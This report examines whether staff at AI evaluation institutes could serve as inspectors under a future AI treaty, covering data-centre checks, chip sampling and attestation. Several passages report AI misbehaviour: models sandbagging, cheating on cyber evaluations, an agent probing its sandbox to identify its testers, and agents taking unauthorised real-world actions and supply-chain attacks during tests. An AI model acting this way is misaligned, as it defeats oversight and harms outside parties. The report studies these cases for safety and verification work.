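# The skills gap between AI evaluation staff and a treaty verification inspectorate

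## What AI institutes test and what a treaty inspectorate would check

An AI institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models. Its staff run evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, and report the results to ministers and to the companies that build the models. Verification is an older practice. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), defines it as gathering and analysing information to judge whether the parties to an agreement are complying. A treaty's inspectorate is the staff who do this work, both in the field and at headquarters.

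No AI treaty with an inspectorate exists, though several groups have drafted or sketched one. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals and finds on-site inspectors in seven of them. If governments signed such a treaty, the AI institutes would be the obvious first place to look for inspectors, because they already employ people who understand frontier models (the most capable ones at any given time). The skills gap is the difference between the work those people do now and the work a treaty would give them.

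### How an institute evaluates a model

The UK AI Security Institute, a research organisation in the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests leading models before and after their release. By late 2025 its staff had studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Some of their tests are question sets marked by software. In others, a model has to work through a simulated environment, such as a computer network. Experts also red-team models, which means attacking their safeguards as a hostile user would.

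Testers cannot run an experiment to see whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, so they test the model for the skills that person would need. The institute wrote more than 280 open-ended questions each in biology and chemistry, on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models passed the experts' biology score in early 2024.

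Correct answers don't show that a model can do the work, so the testers also ask models for protocols, the step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure. Another AI model grades each protocol out of ten, and a score below five means that at least one essential component is missing. Laboratory workers then tried a selection of the protocols to check the grades. In a further study, people without a scientific background wrote protocols for viral recovery, a procedure for obtaining live virus, some with a frontier model and others with only the internet. The odds of a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high in the group with the model, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. Odds are not probabilities, so if one in ten of the internet group had succeeded (an invented figure), about one in three would have succeeded with the model. Writing a feasible protocol is also still far from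 making a weapon.

The ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science compare notes on this kind of work. They are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. Britain became its coordinator that month, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first joint guidance. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the guidance, which covers how to choose benchmarks, keep results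 comparable between testers, draw out a model's best performance, keep logs and fix bugs. This is useful measurement science, but it does not cover how a treaty inspector would establish what a government has been doing.

Evaluators also work by invitation. In September 2026 the Trump administration told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until US authorities had judged them secure, according to *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* (Bloomberg, via NDTV Profit). The administration changed its mind in October, Rozen reported in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, and the British institute regained its early access. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". An inspectorate's access would rest on a treaty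 obligation, which a state could also break, but other parties would then have grounds to complain.

### Two questions about one data centre

In a state that has joined a treaty limiting how much computing goes into AI, an evaluator and an inspector would both have work involving a building with 20,000 AI chips, but their work would hardly overlap.

| | Can this model help build a weapon? | Did this state run more computing than it declared? |
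|---|---|---|
| Input | A model trained in the building, which the developer opens to testers | The state's declaration of its chips, sites and workloads |
| Evidence | Test scores, graded protocols, trials with human users | Chip counts, power and network readings, camera footage, reruns of declared work, satellite images |
| Who gathers it | Machine-learning researchers, with biologists, chemists and security experts | Inspectors on site, technicians who look after the sensors, analysts at headquarters |
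| Adversary | A would-be attacker, whose part the testers play; possibly the model, if it underperforms on purpose | The state, which controls the building and may have others |

Evaluators never need to visit. They can run the same test ten times, as the UK AI Security Institute normally does, and the developer generally wants them to succeed. The only adversarial risk comes from the model itself, which would spoil the result if it did badly on purpose (testers call this sandbagging). The institute found that models could sometimes sandbag when instructed to, and at the time of its report had no evidence of a model trying it unprompted.

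An inspector starts with a claim from someone who has a reason to distort it. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how inspectors would check such a claim at a declared site, which is one the state has reported under the treaty. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips, with tamper-proof cameras on the machines and meters on the power supply and the network. They would also rerun a share of the declared workloads to see whether the results match. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents (a common unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip) draw about 10 megawatts, so a site that declares 20,000 should draw about 20 megawatts. A steady draw of 30 megawatts would point to extra chips or very wasteful cooling, and the inspector would have to know enough about the building to tell which.

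A reading of 20 megawatts, on the other hand, does not show what the chips were computing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to check this. The verifier records all traffic in and out of the data centre as timestamped hashes, short codes that would no longer match if anyone altered the data. The state must later show that its declared workloads correspond to the recorded traffic. The paper excludes undeclared hardware, which is fair for a technical proposal but matters a great deal for treaty verification, because a state could pass this test at every declared site and run the forbidden work somewhere else.

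Koopmanschap and Barten expect verification to fail first at finding undeclared sites. They write that satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that catalogues large data centres from public sources, has located the buildings that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It looked only for large sites, so a determined search would find more, but the remainder is large. Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about declared sites, where somebody can cut the power as a last resort. However, they considered only technical feasibility, not the legal, commercial and sovereignty objections that an inspector seeking entry would face.

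*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as deployable now, though it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think that states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme they describe would need purpose-built monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides have checked and trust to run sensitive computations. Until such equipment exists, people would have to do its work. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes furthest in this direction. Where existing methods cannot give enough assurance, the state must switch the chips off, and inspectors or some other approved method must continually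 confirm that they stay off, a job that involves very little machine learning.

The division in the table is less clean than it looks, since rerunning a declared workload is close to what institute staff do every day. The skills needed also depend on the treaty's wording. Leklem and Maheshwari's *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* makes this point by comparing AI with chemical weapons. Sarin has no civilian use, so an inspector who finds it doesn't have to judge what it is for. The same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so somebody has to judge whether the resulting capability is dangerous. A treaty that capped computing would mostly need people who can count and trace, while one that banned dangerous capabilities would also need evaluators inside the inspectorate.

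### Who sends the inspectors

Most of the precedents come from three international organisations. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that nuclear material and facilities stay in peaceful use, mainly under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The IAEA (2025) reported more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities in 2024.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, has about 100 international civil servants to verify compliance with the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, according to Leklem and Maheshwari. In the best-known case of defiance, Syria used chemical weapons, failed to comply with inspections and lost certain rights under the convention, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024).

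The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) prepares to verify a ban on nuclear test explosions that states agreed to in 1996 but is not yet in force. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) outlines how the organization's sensor stations detect the acoustic waves and airborne particles that explosions produce, and how analysts infer where they came from. Leklem and Maheshwari count 337 of these facilities.

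All three employ their own staff, but inspections can be organised in other ways. Leklem and Maheshwari distinguish three inspector models. In the party-on-party model, states inspect each other. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived for thirteen years beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. In the agreement-established model, the treaty creates a new organisation, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did with the OPCW. In the delegated model, the parties give the task to an existing body. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is an example, since the IAEA had already existed for eleven years when states concluded the treaty.

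The choice of inspectorate determines who employs the inspectors. Party-on-party inspectors work for their own governments, and an AI institute could in principle lend them. Inspectors of the other two kinds are international civil servants. Even with an international inspectorate, governments would still need verification staff of their own, because, as UNIDIR points out, states with sophisticated technical capabilities usually want to keep their own means of checking on others. In a country with a good AI institute, the national and international verification agencies might both try to recruit the same few people.

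### Counting inspectors in past treaties

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University has data on how often states chose each model. In April 2026 it invited more than 20 teams to spend two days online applying *AMC Data*, its existing collection of datasets on arms control agreements, to AI governance. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, sorts the collection's 99 verified compliance mechanisms (each an arrangement for checking one thing) by who does the checking. Of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral agreements, 58 (95%) rely on the parties' own inspectors. Of the 38 in multilateral agreements, 53% have the parties check each other, 26% use a body created by the treaty and 21% use an outside body.

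The same team looked at challenge verifications, which are checks prompted by doubt about a particular state rather than by a timetable. Institutional bodies carry out 9 of the 13, but only 21% of all mechanisms. This difference is plausible, since an accusation from a neutral secretariat is harder to dismiss than one from a rival. But the sample is small, and if institutional bodies carried out seven instead of nine, their share would fall from 69% to 54%.

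Chennery and colleagues report that the 99 mechanisms come from 31 agreements, while Leklem and Maheshwari, who worked on the same data at the same event, report 33 treaties. Neither team explains the difference, but it probably doesn't affect the findings, since their percentages agree.

More importantly, the 99 are provisions on paper. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* explains that the working group behind the database classifies the content of agreements, so a provision that nobody has ever invoked counts as much as one under which inspectors go out every week. This matters most for the challenge figures, because Leklem and Maheshwari themselves observe that formal challenge inspections have gone unused when a great power backed the suspected violator.

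The sample also includes only agreements where governments had already accepted verification. Tefera, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined 128 agreements in the same database and found that nearly 40% have no oversight. States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The danger of a weapon is also not enough to make states agree to inspections. Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on the strength of their verification. START I, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons between Washington and Moscow, scored about 59, and the Biological Weapons Convention scored about 19. The team chose the weights behind the scores, but few people would argue that the gap reflects how dangerous the weapons are. The team attributes it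 to politics, because the two superpowers had equal reason and equal ability to demand strict checks of each other.

If the United States and China alone made an AI agreement, precedent suggests that each would send its own inspectors. For agreements with many parties, the record is split almost evenly, so Leklem and Maheshwari go beyond it when they conclude that a multilateral AI treaty requires a purpose-built inspectorate. They may well be right, but their case has to rest on the practical difficulty of coordinating hundreds of mutual inspections. Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with bilateral oversight between governments and AI laboratories. The data are even less useful for judging that proposal, because a company is not a treaty party and all 61 bilateral mechanisms come from agreements between states.

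A count of past treaties is also little guide to the content of the inspectors' work. Leklem and Maheshwari note that the chemical inspectors' protocols date from 1997 and largely still hold because chemical weapons have not fundamentally changed. They put the cycle for AI capabilities at 6 to 24 months, and AI companies would pay people who can keep rewriting the protocols at that pace far more than an inspectorate would.

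## Who works at the AI institutes

The UK AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff. Its policy, operations and strategy teams come partly from the national security community and the prime minister's office, but it doesn't say how many people are in them. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts the entire workforce at roughly 100. That total is too low if the institute's count is right, though the newspaper may only have been rounding. In May 2024 the institute reported a technical team of more than 30 researchers, so the team has roughly tripled since then.

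The leaders of the UK AI Security Institute come from AI companies, universities, finance and intelligence. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, was the chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, previously led OpenAI's governance team and also advises the prime minister on AI. Ian Hogarth, the chair, is a technology investor. Beaumont's background is the closest to treaty verification, which relies heavily on intelligence. However, running AI for an intelligence agency is a different job from working out what another state is hiding.

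The institute's description of its staff mentions nobody who has inspected anything under a treaty. The New York Times calls the institute a mix of "weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers", but it uses "weapons inspectors" figuratively. The newspaper's example of the work is four people getting a chatbot to ignore its safeguards.

### The American centre

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in the autumn of 2026, but its job adverts predate the change and use the old abbreviation.

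The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes CAISI as tiny but gives no headcount. In mid-2026 Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the British institute had more than three times as many staff. CAISI would then have at most 33 people if the British institute has 100, or at most 49 if it has 150. The United States once kept thirty inspectors at a single Soviet missile factory, about as many people as CAISI may employ in total.

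Transformer writes that CAISI is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). But the centre has had trouble keeping its leaders. In April 2026 the White House removed a new director, Collin Burns, after four days. His successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials out of the centre, which has about 30 staff.

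CAISI's remit also fits awkwardly with a treaty. NIST lists CAISI's tasks as including guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A NIST presentation (2026) adds tracking strategic competition with China and protecting American AI from adversaries. People who follow Chinese AI closely could be very useful to an inspectorate, but China might well object to inspectors from an office that treats it as a competitor.

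Australia's institute, the newest of the three, opened in 2026 with much the same kind of people as the older two. Good Ancestors, an Australian advocacy group, described the founding posts to potential applicants. The two leadership posts were a general manager and a head of research and testing. Other staff were divided into three streams, including one for research scientists and one for engineers.

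### What the job adverts ask for

Job adverts give a rough idea of the skills an institute wants. On 13 June 2026, the *AI Security Institute* page on the recruitment site Built In London listed five British posts. One was on the Red Team. The others were for an engineer to develop the software that runs the institute's evaluations, a software engineer, a researcher on AI's effects on society, and a head of engineering for the chemistry and biology team.

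One day's list is a small sample, so this section also includes eight posts from the institute's job board with deadlines between 7 June and 30 September. Three were in chemistry and biology: *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio*, *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* and *Technical Programme Manager, Chem-Bio*. Two were for people who study the models themselves, *Misuse Red Team* and *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, the latter on a team that studies whether evaluations stay reliable as models become more opaque. The other three were a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, a *Research Engineer* for the Societal Impacts team and a *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* to protect the institute's platform.

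Five job adverts from NIST, an American agency, show a similar pattern. *Apply on USAJobs* is for an AI research scientist who specialises in evaluation methods. The Agent Security notice is for researchers who look for weaknesses in AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves), the cyber notice is for a specialist in offensive hacking, and the biology notice is for somebody to evaluate AI models trained on biological data. The fifth, *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, is for a role that combines evaluation with briefing officials on foreign AI.

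| Main skill | UK, listed on 13 June 2026 | UK, deadlines 7 June to 30 September 2026 | US, before the change of name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Cyber | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Biology and chemistry | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Hardware | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Supply-chain tracing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forensics | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intelligence analysis | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Law | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 8 | 5 |

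The two British columns probably both include the same Societal Impacts post, and several entries were judgement calls. The biology and chemistry row counts posts by team, so it overstates how much of the work is biology or chemistry. The head of engineering in the June list would mainly manage software, and only one of the three later posts, the virologist's, is plainly for a laboratory scientist.

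The Frontier Assessment post could also have been classified as intelligence analysis. The holder tracks strategic competition, national security threats and the spread of AI, and writes briefings, which is much of what an analyst at an inspectorate would do. However, the formal entry requirements are experience in information technology and four general competencies, including customer service, so an applicant could meet them without having assessed a secret source or a satellite image.

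Job adverts are an imperfect guide to who works at an institute, because they show where it is expanding or short of people and leave out the staff already in post. A count from the technical job board also misses some British posts. The AI Security Institute advertised for a *Strategy Lead* and a *Workstream Lead, Chem-Bio* on a public-sector site, which listed both under policy. Its careers page mentions secondments too, and a government lawyer or intelligence analyst on loan might never have answered an advert. One advert can also lead to several hires, and the Misuse Red Team's is open to everyone from junior to principal level.

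The wording of job notices can also mislead. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute was inviting expressions of interest in "Agentic Controls and Forensics". Its *Expression of Interest* is for AI researchers with ideas about how to understand misbehaviour by future AI agents, not for people who recover evidence from seized computers. An older notice for a *Principal Platform/ Product Security Engineer* mentions hardware supply chains, but the task is to assess the institute's own suppliers, which has little to do with tracing smuggled chips across borders.

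The zeros in the table are therefore weak evidence that nobody at the institutes has these skills. The British institute is part of a ministry that employs lawyers, and some of its policy staff may well have been intelligence analysts. The zeros across the 18 entries are better evidence that neither government was planning to build a team to inspect hardware or trace chips.

### Are they mostly machine-learning researchers?

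People often describe the institutes as full of machine-learning researchers, and a good deal of evidence supports this. The Misuse Red Team wants applicants who have trained, evaluated or otherwise done research on large language models, preferably with papers at leading machine-learning conferences. Candidates for the British institute's technical posts take coding tests and technical interviews. Many of the senior people come from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or university research groups.

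"Technical staff" includes more than machine-learning specialists. In job adverts from May 2026, the AI Security Institute describes its chemistry and biology team as a mix of machine-learning researchers, software engineers, virologists, bacteriologists, behavioural scientists, biosecurity experts and people who have long worked on chemical and biological weapons policy. The Human Influence team studies how AI systems change people's attitudes and behaviour. It runs randomised trials and draws on cognitive and social science, so its members may never have trained a model.

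The claim also requires machine-learning researchers to outnumber all other staff combined. If the institute had 100 technical staff and 40 others (invented figures), more than 70 of the 100 technical staff would have to be machine-learning researchers. They may be a majority, but nothing the institute says about its workforce establishes this. It is safer to say that most of the staff are technical, that machine-learning research is the largest single background among them, judging by the adverts, and that a substantial minority have other expertise.

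The exact share is not very important for a treaty that limits chips, because a virologist is no better prepared than a machine-learning researcher to count chips in a data centre or follow a shipment through a chain of resellers. The mixture of backgrounds would help more with a treaty that banned dangerous capabilities. The chemical and biological weapons specialists may also know how earlier treaties worked in practice. They are probably the institute's closest equivalent to inspectorate staff, but there is no public figure for their number.

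### Skills that would carry over

Cyber testing is the most obvious of these. The British institute has AI models attack simulated company networks. According to the New York Times, the full attack on one of these networks has 32 steps and would take a skilled human about 20 hours. People who build and mark these tests need to know how an intruder moves through a network and what traces the intrusion leaves. An inspectorate would need the same knowledge to examine network records and to protect its own sensors from a host government with capable hackers.

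The institute's engineers have failed at the second task at least once. In April 2026 they reported an experiment in which they placed an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an environment meant to be sealed off. Despite their initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. An engineer who has seen this happen is likely to be careful about what an inspectorate's monitoring device might reveal while running in somebody else's data centre.

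Evaluators also read a great many transcripts, which record the messages an agent wrote during a task, the commands it ran and the results it got back. The final answer can hide a serious error. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the evaluation of agents, told the Associated Press that an agent might book a flight correctly but make a huge mistake in the process, which only somebody who looks at all the steps will notice.

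Models also cheat on tests. In July 2026 the British institute reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and CAISI has written about the same problem. A tester who looked only at the scores would have credited the models with abilities they had not shown.

Long tasks produce more text than anyone can read, so the institute has built software to help. In early 2026 it published a step-by-step method for using its first tool, Inspect Scout. In October it released Transect, which helps an evaluator follow an agent's work, choose passages that need a closer look and then check the resulting interpretation against the transcript. An inspector with a month of data-centre logs would have to work in much the same order. Checking the interpretation is especially important in a treaty dispute, because the accused government will search the same record for another explanation.

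In the late summer of 2026 the institute had to investigate one of its own routine cyber evaluations, during which AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute published an incident report and, on 1 October, an account of the changes it had made to the security of its tests. On 23 October it published an investigation into why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through something the target relies on, such as a software supplier. To reconstruct such an incident, investigators have to establish from the records which agent did what, in what order, and whether anybody had permitted it. An inspector who suspected an undeclared training run would ask similar questions about a cluster of chips.

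Evaluators can then test their explanations. The institute ran simulations that gave models the opportunity to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks. It reported on 28 September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took that opportunity more often than the company's previous models. An inspector can rerun a declared workload, but cannot repeat a government's decision to hide one to test an explanation for it.

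A more important difference is who keeps the records. The institute's staff worked with records from their own platform, had decided what to record, and could ask the colleagues who ran the test. An inspector would get the logs from the government under suspicion and would first have to find out whether they were complete. The institute's published work on transcripts is mostly practice in reading records closely, which is a separate skill from questioning where they came from.

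Some of its other work comes closer to dealing with a dishonest opponent. The Control Red Team stress-tests the systems AI companies use to monitor their own agents, looking for misbehaviour that a monitor would miss. If a treaty relied on cameras, power meters and network recorders, somebody would have to stress-test them in a similar way before they went into service. The institute has also used an auditing game, in which one team hides something and another tries to find it, to compare ten methods of detecting sandbagging. Arms control inspectors train in a similar way, with colleagues playing the evasive host.

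Institute staff have also taught outsiders. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Peter Wallich, a former institute adviser, says that a course he developed with a colleague has reached more than 400 civil servants. A new inspectorate would have to recruit people who know power systems, customs records or treaty law and explain AI to them, so teaching experience may be as valuable as testing experience. Wallich also mentions slow security clearances, which can keep experts from sharing what they know in classified settings.

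Evaluators mostly see finished models, so it is less clear how much they know about training. The New York Times reports that the British institute's researchers receive no information about how the top models are made, but the institute claims "privileged access" to the companies' development approaches. Both could be true if the companies discuss their safety methods but not the details of their training runs. In that case, even the best-informed government evaluators would have little practice judging whether a declared training run was plausible.

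### The European AI Office as an enforcement body

The British institute has no regulatory power, and AI companies have no legal obligation to listen to CAISI. The European AI Office, by contrast, is part of the European Commission and supervises the rules in the EU's AI Act of 2024 for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce those rules. It can demand documents and information from a developer, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

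The evaluations require the same kinds of people as in London or Washington, but the rest of the work requires different people. Staff have to write document requests that a company's lawyers cannot easily evade, and notice what is missing from the replies. If the case ends in a fine, the company can challenge it before the EU's Court of Justice, so staff have to turn a technical finding into a reasoned legal decision, with evidence that can withstand challenges from opposing experts. Evaluators would need to keep records that meet this standard from the first day of a test, and it is stricter than the standard for scientific writing.

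Of the bodies described here, the AI Office therefore has the work most like an inspectorate's, and a few years of enforcement could give Europe staff who are used to arguing over disputed evidence. But they will be arguing with companies, which must eventually deal with the Commission if they want to sell in Europe. A government that dislikes an inspectorate's questions can refuse to answer them or leave the treaty.

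## On-site skills: data centres, chips and logs

No inspectorate has ever inspected a large AI data centre under a treaty, and the closest existing procedure comes from export control. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how American officials or accredited auditors could check that exported chips are still where the buyer said they would be. It rates on-site inspection as highly effective but costly. Those inspectors only have to establish where the chips are, whereas a treaty inspector might also have to find out what the chips had computed, which requires several more kinds of expertise and some equipment that nobody has built yet.

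### The papers and the building

Avellar and Grunewald would have the owner begin the inspection by sending an inventory with serial numbers, a rack map showing where each machine is, shipping and receiving logs, and the names and credentials of everyone who will escort the inspectors.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) proposes a "Hardware Inventory Report" for a treaty. It is based on the list that states give the IAEA of all nuclear material at a facility, with its type, quantity, form and location and any changes since the last report. The AI version would list chips, other processors, memory, storage, network equipment and cooling systems. Krawec rates this as hard to carry out, mainly because no central body has the power to demand such a report. A treaty could create that body, but somebody would still have to keep the list up to date.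 American export records, for example, show how many chips a buyer has received over the years, not how many are in the building today.

On arrival, a data-centre engineer compares the building with its drawings. The IAEA does the same at nuclear facilities, preferably during construction, to check for hidden rooms or pipes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) suggests that AI inspectors could adopt the practice, though only as a supplement to stronger methods. In a building finished before the treaty, the engineer would have to measure rooms, follow cables and pipes, and compare the transformers and cooling plant with the declared load. If a site declares 20 megawatts but has cooling for 40, the extra capacity might be for a planned extension or for a hall missing from the drawings.

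An evaluation researcher could learn in a few days to walk through a data centre with a floor plan and note what doesn't match, but judging whether the host's explanation for a mismatch is plausible takes years of work on such buildings.

### How many chips to check

New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, let inspectors count the warheads on a missile one by one. Counting 20,000 chips inside closed servers would take too long, so inspectors under an AI treaty would check a random sample against the inventory.

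If a share p of the declared chips is missing, one random check finds its chip in place with probability 1 − p. The chance that n checks all do so is about (1 − p)^n, so the chance of finding at least one missing chip is about 1 − (1 − p)^n. A 95% chance of detection needs roughly 3/p checks.

| Share missing | Chips missing out of 20,000 | Random checks for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,000 | 29 |
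| 1% | 200 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 2,995 |

The formula allows for checking the same chip twice, which inspectors would avoid. Avoiding repeats makes little difference in the first two rows but lowers the last figure to about 2,780.

Inspectors probably don't need to find 20 missing chips. Baker and colleagues are concerned with AI projects using thousands of chips for several months, and a state that took 2,000 chips from this one site would probably be found out within 30 checks. Small shares matter more if the state takes them from many sites, because 1% from each of fifty sites this size would be 10,000 chips. Inspectors could then make about 300 checks in total, drawn from all fifty sites together, provided the state could not move chips between sites while the inspectors were travelling.

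Ordinary repairs would also complicate a search for very small gaps. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a site with 20,000 chips would replace about 90 a year. If the owner updated the inventory every three months, about 22 entries could be out of date by the end of the quarter, which is more than the 20 missing chips in the table's last row.

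The calculation depends on the inspectors being able to choose at random. They would have to draw the serial numbers after arriving, go straight to the racks and have the right to open any of them. If the host closes one hall for maintenance that day, the sample covers only the other halls.

Inspectors can also weaken a sample by checking every chip in a few servers for convenience. Suppose each server holds eight chips and the inspectors check every chip in 38 servers, or 304 chips in total. If the state has removed 1% of the chips by taking whole servers, the inspectors have only a 32% chance of noticing, because they have in effect made 38 checks. To reach 95%, they would have to pick chips individually and open close to 300 different servers.

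Evaluation researchers would be good at this part of the job because they work with samples and confidence intervals all the time. They could learn to read a rack map and find a serial number in a day or two. The host's technicians would probably open the servers while the inspectors watched.

### When the serial number is false

The calculation also assumes that a chip with the right serial number is the right chip. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Supermicro with conspiring to smuggle AI servers to China. According to Fortune (2026), the prosecutors allege that the defendants filled a warehouse in Southeast Asia with thousands of dummy servers after the real ones had left for China. Surveillance cameras allegedly filmed two people using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the dummies, which were then allegedly used to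 deceive auditors from the US Department of Commerce. The indictment also describes a defendant who posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection, Avellar and Grunewald report. Supermicro is not a defendant, as the company noted in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

If the allegations are true, almost any server the auditors picked would have been a dummy, so they needed a way to recognise one rather than a larger sample. Let d be the probability that an inspector examining a fake recognises it. The chance of detection then falls to about 1 − (1 − pd)^n. With 1% of the chips replaced by fakes and d at 10%, 300 checks give a 26% chance of catching one, and a 95% chance takes about 3,000. If d is zero, inspectors will find no fakes even if they read the stickers on all 20,000 chips.

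Raising d requires an electronics specialist. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment works and examining labels for signs of tampering, which would catch an empty box. A more careful cheat could move the identifier from a missing chip to a different working one. To detect that, a specialist would have to compare the circuit board, chip markings and behaviour under load with those of a genuine example, and might need a laboratory.

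A variant of another of their proposals could supply the laboratory. American officials would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby embassy or consulate. The government could lend the owner replacements in the meantime. A treaty inspectorate could take a few chips away on similar terms. An evaluation researcher could learn to spot a crude dummy chip, but would need more than a short course to become a hardware forensic examiner.

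Modern AI chips each contain a secret cryptographic key that they can use to prove their identity, a process called attestation. Typically, the inspector sends a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. A dummy chip has no key, so it cannot produce a valid signature. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a first screen and attestation of a powered-on chip as confirmation, though attestation would take more time. Almost anyone at an AI institute could run such a test.

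The weak point is the chip's key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses chips that prove their location by how quickly they answer signals from servers at known places, and warns that someone who extracted a chip's key could fake its location. A stolen key would presumably also let another device answer an inspector's challenge, so the hardware specialist would still have to judge how well the chip protects its key.

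### Verification inside the chip

On-chip verification uses features of an AI chip to help show what its owner has done with it. Attestation is the simplest form. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each designed to detect violations independently. One is on-chip, two use separate devices attached to the machines, and three depend on people (whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence). Their working paper from RAND, an American research organisation, draws on published research and 18 interviews with experts. It had not been formally peer reviewed.

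The on-chip layer depends on secure boot, which ensures that a chip starts only with approved system software. If a treaty body helped approve that software, the chip could sign a certificate for each job, recording which code and data went into a model or which model produced an answer. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties put encrypted data into a program that both have examined, and then signs the result. An inspectorate could use it to test a state's model without seeing the model or revealing the test questions.

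AI institutes have some experience with Confidential Computing. The UK AI Security Institute has used it to run confidential safety evaluations in a pilot project with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology organisation. An evaluator who worked on that project would understand what the signed result is supposed to prove.

A hardware security specialist would have to judge whether the signature can be trusted, and such technology has a poor record. Baker and colleagues report that in 2020 researchers, including a graduate student, broke a security-certified Intel component. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the technology. Manufacturers can fix some faults with new software but not those in the silicon, and replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The inspectorate might also distrust whoever made the chips, since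 Chinese inspectors would have to rely on security features designed by an American company, and American inspectors might face the same problem with Huawei's chips.

### Seals and cameras

Counting chips shows only what was in the building that day. Between visits, inspectors would depend on seals and cameras, and at each visit an electronics technician would have to check that both still worked and that nobody had tampered with them.

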